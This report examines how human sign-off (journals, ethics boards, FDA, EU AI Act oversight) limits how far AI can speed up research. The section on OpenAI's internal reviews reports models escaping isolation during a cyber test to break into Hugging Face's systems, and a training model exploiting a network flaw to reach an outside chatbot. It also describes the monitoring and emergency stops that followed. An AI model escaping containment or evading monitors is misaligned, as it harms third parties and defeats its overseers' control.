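The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds that automation has advanced fastest in computational and formal sciences, where a machine can rerun and check the work with little effort. It lists scientific sign-off, validation and the rejection of weak ideas among the parts of research that have been hardest to automate. Fields also differ greatly in how much sign-off they need. The journal waits in this table come from Huisman and Smits.

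| Field | Approval before the work starts | Average wait at the journal | Other slow steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 22 weeks | Few |
| Computer science | Usually none | 22 weeks (same figure as mathematics) | Computing time |
| Chemistry and cell biology | Seldom, apart from biosafety | 14 weeks (natural sciences) | Experiments |
| Surveys | Often a decision that the study is exempt | 23 weeks (social sciences) | Collecting answers |
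| Studies of patients | Ethics board | 12 weeks (medicine) | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Drug trials | Ethics board and FDA | 12 weeks (medicine) | Recruitment, dosing and follow-up |

Mathematicians don't need permission to start work, but they wait almost twice as long as medical researchers for a journal's decision. If AI does a year of mathematical work 100 times faster, the proof is ready in less than four days. Journal review still takes about five months, so if the work counts only once a journal accepts it, the total time falls from 17 months to just over five, a gain of 3.3 times. If a preprint is enough, the gain is 100 times. The larger figure is more accurate for proofs checked by computer, because readers have good reason to accept them before any reviewer does.

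AI research inside a company faces even fewer requirements. A team that tests a new way to train a model on its own computers generally doesn't need an outside license or approval from a journal or ethics board. The company may require internal reviews, but it can change those at any time.

In chemistry and cell biology, lab work is likely to limit output before sign-off requirements do. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, in which scientists found AI less helpful at the bench. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats testing AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck. The hypotheses in that backlog are usually waiting for experiments, which no rule requires a person to perform.

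The wait for an exemption is short, but it adds a lot to the time a survey takes. A one-week wait nearly triples the total time for a four-day survey.

Drug trials need the most approvals but lose a smaller share of their time to them, because so much of the other work is slow. AI can already speed up the paperwork. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AI cut the time needed to draft parts of an investigational new drug application (IND) by about 97%. The trials of nintedanib and the application that followed took 41 months. If AI had halved recruitment time and done all the analysis and paperwork instantly, they would have taken 26.5 months, making the process about 1.5 times as fast. If the FDA had also decided instantly, they would have taken 21 months, about half the actual time. Patients would have spent 13 of those 21 months taking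 the drug and being monitored.

### Tenfold progress or weak links

In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says he thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold gain, the same as in the 3.6-month project. If AI only did the same rounds faster, five months of sign-off in every round would make that gain impossible.

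Amodei expects AI to change the rounds themselves. Better judgment would let researchers skip experiments that would fail. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs help only a little, so measuring the benefit takes many patients. A smaller trial could be enough to show that a drug with a large effect works, and regulators can move quickly when the evidence is clear, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. He accepts that human institutions will slow things down at first, but expects intelligence to provide ways around many of the obstacles.

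Choosing better experiments could make up for a lot of waiting. If AI needed three rounds where people need seven, the 4.2-fold gain would rise to almost 10-fold. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model. One of their eight respondents described spending 12 months in the laboratory trying to optimize the wrong thing, which is more than twice as long as five months of sign-off. The same respondent wasn't sure that AI with human-level judgment would have avoided the mistake, and worried that a robotic laboratory could waste money faster.

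Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly even when the technology is ready. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. On this view, sign-off is a lasting part of research, and abolishing it wouldn't remove the other causes of slow change. In *Could AI slow science?* they add that what helps individual scientists may not help science as a whole. If a field can absorb only so many new ideas a year, publishing many more papers may make the important ones harder to find.

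*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, offers a way to quantify the disagreement. It models production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the slowest tasks, the "weak links", limit total output. The model fits past automation in the United States and predicts a slow acceleration, with output about 4% higher by 2040 and about 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. These forecasts are for the whole economy rather than for science, and output could exceed them if AI improves much faster than past machines did.

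The same reasoning applies fairly directly to research. If sign-off takes up 5 of a project's 36 months and never gets faster, the project can speed up at most 7.2 times, even if AI eliminates every other delay, including the biological ones. If sign-off takes one month, the limit is 36 times. A delay that looks trivial today can therefore matter a great deal later, but how much it matters depends heavily on how long it is at the start.

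Sign-off also differs from most weak links because scientists can spend time on it that they used to spend on other tasks. If AI took over most of the writing and analysis, researchers could spend 1,000 hours a year on checking instead of 200, and so sign off five times as much work under the same rules. The extra hours wouldn't speed up a board that meets once a month, unless some of the researchers joined it and it met more often.

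The evidence so far fits different views in different fields. In mathematics, where little sign-off is required, AI has already produced major proofs, and progress looks more like what Amodei describes. Across science as a whole, saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speedup of about 1.2 times, much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The survey doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which concerns more powerful systems than most of the surveyed scientists were using. A better test would be whether drugs that AI helped to discover need fewer and shorter trials than other drugs, since cutting a year from a trial would save more time than removing every approval it requires before its first patient.

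## How the requirements change, and how fast

Rules on human sign-off change at very different speeds. Journals banned AI authors within about eight weeks of ChatGPT's release, while the last full revision of the Common Rule took seven and a half years. The estimates of how much sign-off hinders research assume that the rules stay the same while AI improves.

| Change | Type of rule | Clock starts | Final decision | In effect | Total |
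|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals ban AI authors | Private policy | November 30, 2022 | Late January 2023 | At once | 8 weeks |
| *Science* bans AI-written text | Private policy | November 30, 2022 | January 26, 2023 | At once | 8 weeks |
| *Science* allows it again | Private policy | January 26, 2023 | November 16, 2023 | At once | 10 months |
| NIH requires a single ethics board | Funder's terms | December 3, 2014 | June 21, 2016 | January 25, 2018 | 3 years |
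| ICH E6, third revision | Guidance (in the US) | January 2017 | January 6, 2025 | July 23, 2025 (EU) | 8.5 years |
| Common Rule revision | Regulation | July 26, 2011 | January 19, 2017 | January 21, 2019 | 7.5 years |

The time each change took is counted from the first formal proposal, if there was one. Journals rarely publish proposals, so the two bans are counted from the release of ChatGPT, and the reversal from the ban it reversed.

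### Journals: a ban and a reversal within a year

Within about a week in late January 2023, thousands of journals ruled out ChatGPT as an author, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. *Science* also banned text, figures and images made with AI, and treated violations as scientific misconduct. Its authors already had to certify that their work was original, and the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, considered text from ChatGPT plagiarized.

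Ten months later *Science* dropped its ban on AI-generated text. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors who used AI had to mention it in the cover letter and acknowledgments, and give the full prompt and the tool's version in the methods section. AI-generated images still needed the editors' permission. The editors said they had started with a very restrictive policy while they watched what scientists would accept, and that other editors' organizations had since changed their advice.

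Other publishers have adopted similar policies. MIT Comm Lab (2023), in a guide updated in November 2026, reports that most publishers now permit generative AI if authors disclose it. AI still can't be listed as an author, and many journals still bar reviewers from using it. Journals have quickly let AI do more of the work on a paper, but they still want a person to be responsible for it.

A journal can move this fast because a few editors can rewrite its policy and authors need no new equipment or staff to comply. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) called the authorship bans a knee-jerk reaction to a handful of papers that had listed the chatbot as an author. That may be fair, but *Science* could correct a hasty rule almost as easily as it had adopted one.

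### Why the government changes took years

NIH's single-board policy took about three years to go from draft to effect, even though NIH, as the funder, could set its own terms. About half of that time came after NIH had made its decision. NIH published a draft in December 2014 and received 167 comments. It issued the final policy 18 months later and planned to apply it from May 25, 2017 (NIH 2016). In December 2016 it moved the start to September 25, 2017 (NIH 2016), and in June 2017 it moved the start again, to January 25, 2018 (NIH 2017).

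The Common Rule took longer at nearly every stage. The government first asked for ideas in July 2011. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies issued a full proposal more than four years later, on September 8, 2015 (HHS, 2018). They published the final rule 16 months later, on the last full day of the Obama administration, and gave universities a year to prepare.

Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) recounts that the agencies announced a six-month delay on January 17, 2018, two days before the new rule was due to start. Universities that had already changed their software and training had to change them back. Commenters described chaos, and one called the agencies' handling of the revision a betrayal of ethics boards. A second delay moved the main compliance date to January 21, 2019. The requirement to use a single ethics board for most multi-site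 studies kept its original date of January 20, 2020, eight and a half years after the process began.

The clinical practice guideline ICH E6 took about as long to revise. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted the second revision in November 2016. Two months later it proposed a much broader overhaul, but it did not approve a plan for the third revision until November 2019. A draft followed in May 2023 and the final text in January 2025. The EU began to apply it that July, five years and eight months after ICH approved the plan, and the FDA published it as guidance in September.

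### Does a rule's legal rank predict its speed?

In these cases private policies changed fastest and government rules slowest, as one would expect. But the ICH guideline took longer than the Common Rule, even though guidance ranks below a regulation and does not bind anyone in the United States. Changes from earlier in this reference fit the ranking even less well:

- NIH's cap of six applications took effect about ten weeks after NIH announced it. The cap and the single-board policy are both funder's terms, yet one took weeks and the other three years.
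- The US patent office withdrew its guidance on AI-assisted inventions after 21 months and replaced it the same day.
- Illinois passed its law on AI therapy, a statute, in little more than half a year.
- In December 2016 Congress told HHS to bring the FDA's rules on human subjects into line with the Common Rule within three years. The FDA proposed its own single-board requirement in September 2022 and is still considering it.

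Revising the Common Rule took seven and a half years, but the agencies postponed the revision with two days' notice by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The legal procedure for issuing a regulation ordinarily takes at least a few months, but other factors account for most of the time the revision took.

The number of organizations that have to agree seems to predict speed better than rank does. One editor could change the policy at *Science*, and one agency could change the patent guidance, whereas the Common Rule needed 16 departments and agencies, and ICH needed regulators from several continents. The work a change creates for others matters too. NIH only has to count names to apply its cap, but the single-board policy required universities across the country to sign agreements with one another and rewrite their procedures.

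Rules may also tighten faster than they loosen. The bans on AI authors, the NIH cap and the Illinois law all added restrictions, and each took less than a year. The three slowest changes in the table were meant at least partly to reduce burdens. Exceptions include the reversal at *Science* and Utah's prescribing trial, which began three months after the state signed the contract. A dozen well-documented cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since many of the quick restrictions involved only one organization.

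### What an emergency can speed up

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test of how fast the same institutions can move when they have to. The UK's RECOVERY trial, which compared treatments for hospitalized patients, had a draft protocol on March 10, 2020 and enrolled its first patient on March 19. On June 16, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. That was 98 days after the draft protocol, less time than some US hospitals need to negotiate a contract and open a trial site.

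The ethics committee and the UK medicines regulator both kept their right to approve the trial, and they reviewed it immediately. The investigators made it easy to review and run, with a short protocol, brief forms and follow-up through existing health records. When a patient was too ill to consent, a relative or an independent doctor could agree instead, as UK law already allowed.

Rapid approval accounts for only part of RECOVERY's speed. The trial enrolled more than 11,500 patients in under three months, whereas the nintedanib trials took 16 months to recruit 1,066. RECOVERY also moved quickly because hospitals were full of eligible patients, the government urged doctors to enroll them, and its main outcome was whether a patient was alive after 28 days. The lung disease in the nintedanib trials progresses over years, so an emergency wouldn't make it quicker to study.

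Some requirements lapsed temporarily during the pandemic. From March 2020 to June 30, 2022, the UK health secretary ordered health bodies to share confidential patient information for work on COVID-19. Researchers doing that work didn't need the special approval normally required to use such data without consent. Nearly every US state let doctors licensed elsewhere treat its residents, and most of those waivers have also ended.

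Under a power Congress gave it in 2004, the FDA can authorize unapproved products quickly in an emergency, but it still needs good trials to learn whether they work. It authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 2020, 21 days after the companies applied, with results from a trial of more than 40,000 participants. Its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, on March 28, 2020 rested on much weaker evidence. The FDA revoked that authorization on June 15, ten days after results from the RECOVERY trial showed that the drug did not reduce deaths.

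Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment arms in trials of COVID-19 drugs were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. Ethics boards had approved many small trials that competed for the same patients. Approving those trials faster would not have helped, and boards or funders might have done more good by refusing them.

One US decision went against the trend toward central review. In October 2020, HHS allowed exceptions to the Common Rule's new single-board requirement for research conducted during the pandemic when relying on one board would be impractical. Sharing a board saves time once the agreements are in place, but setting them up can take longer than review by an institution's own board.

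The more lasting changes had mostly begun before the pandemic. In 2018 the UK began piloting a combined review, in which a sponsor sends one application to both the regulator and the ethics committee. It became compulsory for new drug trials in January 2022. The government began consulting on wider reforms the same month. Even with RECOVERY as an example, the resulting regulations didn't take effect until April 28, 2026, more than four years later.

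Ordinary commercial studies in the UK still wait about a month for ethics review. The RECOVERY trial was approved in days during an emergency, partly because it went to the front of every queue, which only a few studies can do at once. Approving every study that quickly would need more reviewers or less work per review.

### Four ways to loosen a requirement

An institution can abolish a sign-off, let one person cover more work, or let AI prepare the decision. Researchers can also move the work to a place with lighter rules. All four are already happening, though not in every case:

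| Area | Abolishing a sign-off | One person covers more | AI prepares the decision | Moving the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Only at a few experimental venues | Yes, journals rarely limit papers per author | Yes, widely | Companies publish results themselves |
| Patents | No | Yes, no limit on patents per inventor | Yes, but a person must conceive the invention | Hardly, most countries have the same rule |
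| Peer review | Preprints skip it | Little sign of it | In trials, though many journals ban it | To preprint servers |
| Grant applications | No | No, NIH has capped it | Limited help only | To private funders |
| Ethics review | For some low-risk work | Yes, one board for many sites | Yes, for applications | To independent boards |
| Drug trials | Not in the United States | To some extent, by delegating routine tasks | Yes, for documents and FDA staff | To Australia and China |
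| Licensed work | Rarely | Starting in Utah | Yes | To states with looser laws |

Most of the approvals that have been abolished were duplicates or covered low-risk research. While the Common Rule revision was on hold, the agencies let universities adopt three of its simplifications early. These narrowed the definition of research, ended yearly reviews for some studies and stopped requiring boards to read grant applications. Under all three, a risky trial still needed a board's approval before it could start.

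Letting one signer cover more work saves more effort, but the institutions that lose control can undermine the arrangement. Under the single-board policy, universities can use a standard agreement called SMART IRB instead of negotiating a new one each time. The Institute for Progress reports that many sites still use "local context" to review the ethics again. Sites have good reason to tell the central board about state law or their own facilities. The institute wants a standard form limited to such facts, so that sites can't use it to reopen questions of risk and consent.

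AI preparation is the most widespread of the four because it usually needs no change in the law. It can also let one person cover more work without anyone deciding that she should. For example, a scientist could sign ten times as many papers without needing any editor to approve the increase.

Researchers can avoid a wait by moving the work elsewhere, but they still have to follow the rules of the place where they want to use the result. A company can run its first trial in Australia and still apply for approval in the United States, because the FDA accepts foreign trials that follow good clinical practice and that it can inspect if necessary. The ICH guideline makes this easier by giving countries a common standard. The company saves time on the early approvals, but the FDA still decides whether the drug works.

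### Who pushes for change and who resists

International competition is the strongest current pressure to loosen the rules for drug trials. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) links the latest US programs to competition from Australia and China, and reports that HHS is considering ending the traditional system of phased trials. A country can easily count the trials it loses, and Operation TrialBlazer was a response to such losses. Mathematicians and philosophers can't put the same pressure on their journals, and nobody has launched a national program to speed up peer review in those fields.

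When submissions outgrew the supply of reviewers, AAAI added reviewing capacity by trying AI reviews, while NIH limited applications. An institution that distrusts AI will tend to limit submissions, so more AI-written work can lead to tighter rules as easily as looser ones.

The comments on NIH's single-board policy show who gains and who loses from a simpler rule. Researchers, scientific societies and most patient groups supported the policy. Researchers complained that repeated reviews often changed only the style of consent forms or protected the hospital from liability. Universities and their associations often shared the goal but opposed making single-board review compulsory. They suggested incentives or a pilot first, and several commenters called the policy an unfunded mandate.

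PRIM&R's *NIH Releases Final Policy* repeats the organization's view that a broad mandate was premature without better evidence on cost, efficiency and the protection of participants. PRIM&R's members work in research oversight, so they had a professional interest in the outcome, but they were right that the evidence was thin.

Liability makes institutions cautious even when someone else makes the decision. Some commenters feared that every hospital relying on the central board would be penalized for its mistakes. The Institute for Progress replies that research lawsuits almost always concern how a team carried out a study, such as poor consent or monitoring, which remains the hospital's responsibility. It thinks universities confuse the risk of a lawsuit with the risk of losing federal funds, which they learned to fear after the suspensions of 1998 to 2002. If that is right, a clear federal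 promise not to punish hospitals for a central board's errors would do more to reduce their caution than another standard contract.

Scandals make rules stricter because the harm can be traced to a particular person and date, unlike the harm from delay. This affects AI more than its error rate would suggest, since a single death after an AI-approved prescription could end a program that had made fewer mistakes than doctors.

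Professionals' self-interest is strongest where a license protects their income. Lovén argues that AI will make licensed work much cheaper to produce while the limited number of license-holders keeps prices high, and that this gap will be politically unstable. He suggests narrower licenses as one remedy. Aviation already has a similar system, in which pilots need a general license and a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. A medical board could approve a particular way of using AI to renew blood pressure prescriptions without deciding whether AI may practice medicine in general. License-holders would probably resist such narrow approvals less than full replacement, though each approval would still take away some of their work.

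### New sign-off at an AI company

Research on AI itself has had little outside sign-off, but companies can impose their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

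During research, the model runs in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a large increase in risk. A review at this transition can stop a dangerous model before it reaches the systems the company uses to build the next one.

OpenAI tightened these rules after its models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives a second reason: early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI published the full system about four and a half months after the incident. This was much faster than the development of the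 Common Rule, because OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Sign-off requirements may grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company's longer-term aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Four outside groups, including the evaluator METR, are also starting to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16).

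The company has meanwhile automated the decision to stop a job when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The change followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to contact an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A machine is better suited to an emergency stop, because a slow response may do much more harm than a false alarm. People have more to contribute to decisions about release, which involve weighing risks that alarms can't measure.

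These reviews could slow AI research noticeably if AI speeds up the rest of the work. If a model takes ten weeks to develop and each of two reviews takes a week, the reviews take up a sixth of the schedule. If AI cuts development to two weeks, they take up half, and the company will be under more pressure to shorten them. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and could relax them as quickly as it wrote them, particularly if a competitor had no such rules.

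### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU has made some human oversight of AI a legal requirement, which companies can't withdraw. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

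These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and education. Oversight duties can therefore take effect years after the law that creates them is adopted.

In most cases the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so one person may oversee a system that makes thousands. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the Act's effect on checking time depends on how closely regulators expect the overseer to watch.

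Most research falls outside these duties. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service. The first exemption covers a model that a biologist builds to predict how proteins fold, but not a general chatbot, because its maker sells it for many purposes. Using a chatbot to suggest experiments isn't a high-risk use anyway. An AI system that diagnoses patients in a trial may well count as high-risk, since many medical devices do.

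The exemption for development is harder to apply to a company like OpenAI. It easily covers training a model in isolation. Once staff in Europe use the model for their daily work, the company has arguably put it into service, even though the public has no access. The legal boundary may therefore fall close to the point where OpenAI has placed its own first review.

Real-world testing doesn't qualify for the development exemption either. A company that tests a hiring system on actual applicants before selling it generally needs their informed consent and must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The FDA's review of a first drug trial similarly has a fixed waiting period that ends even if no official signs anything.
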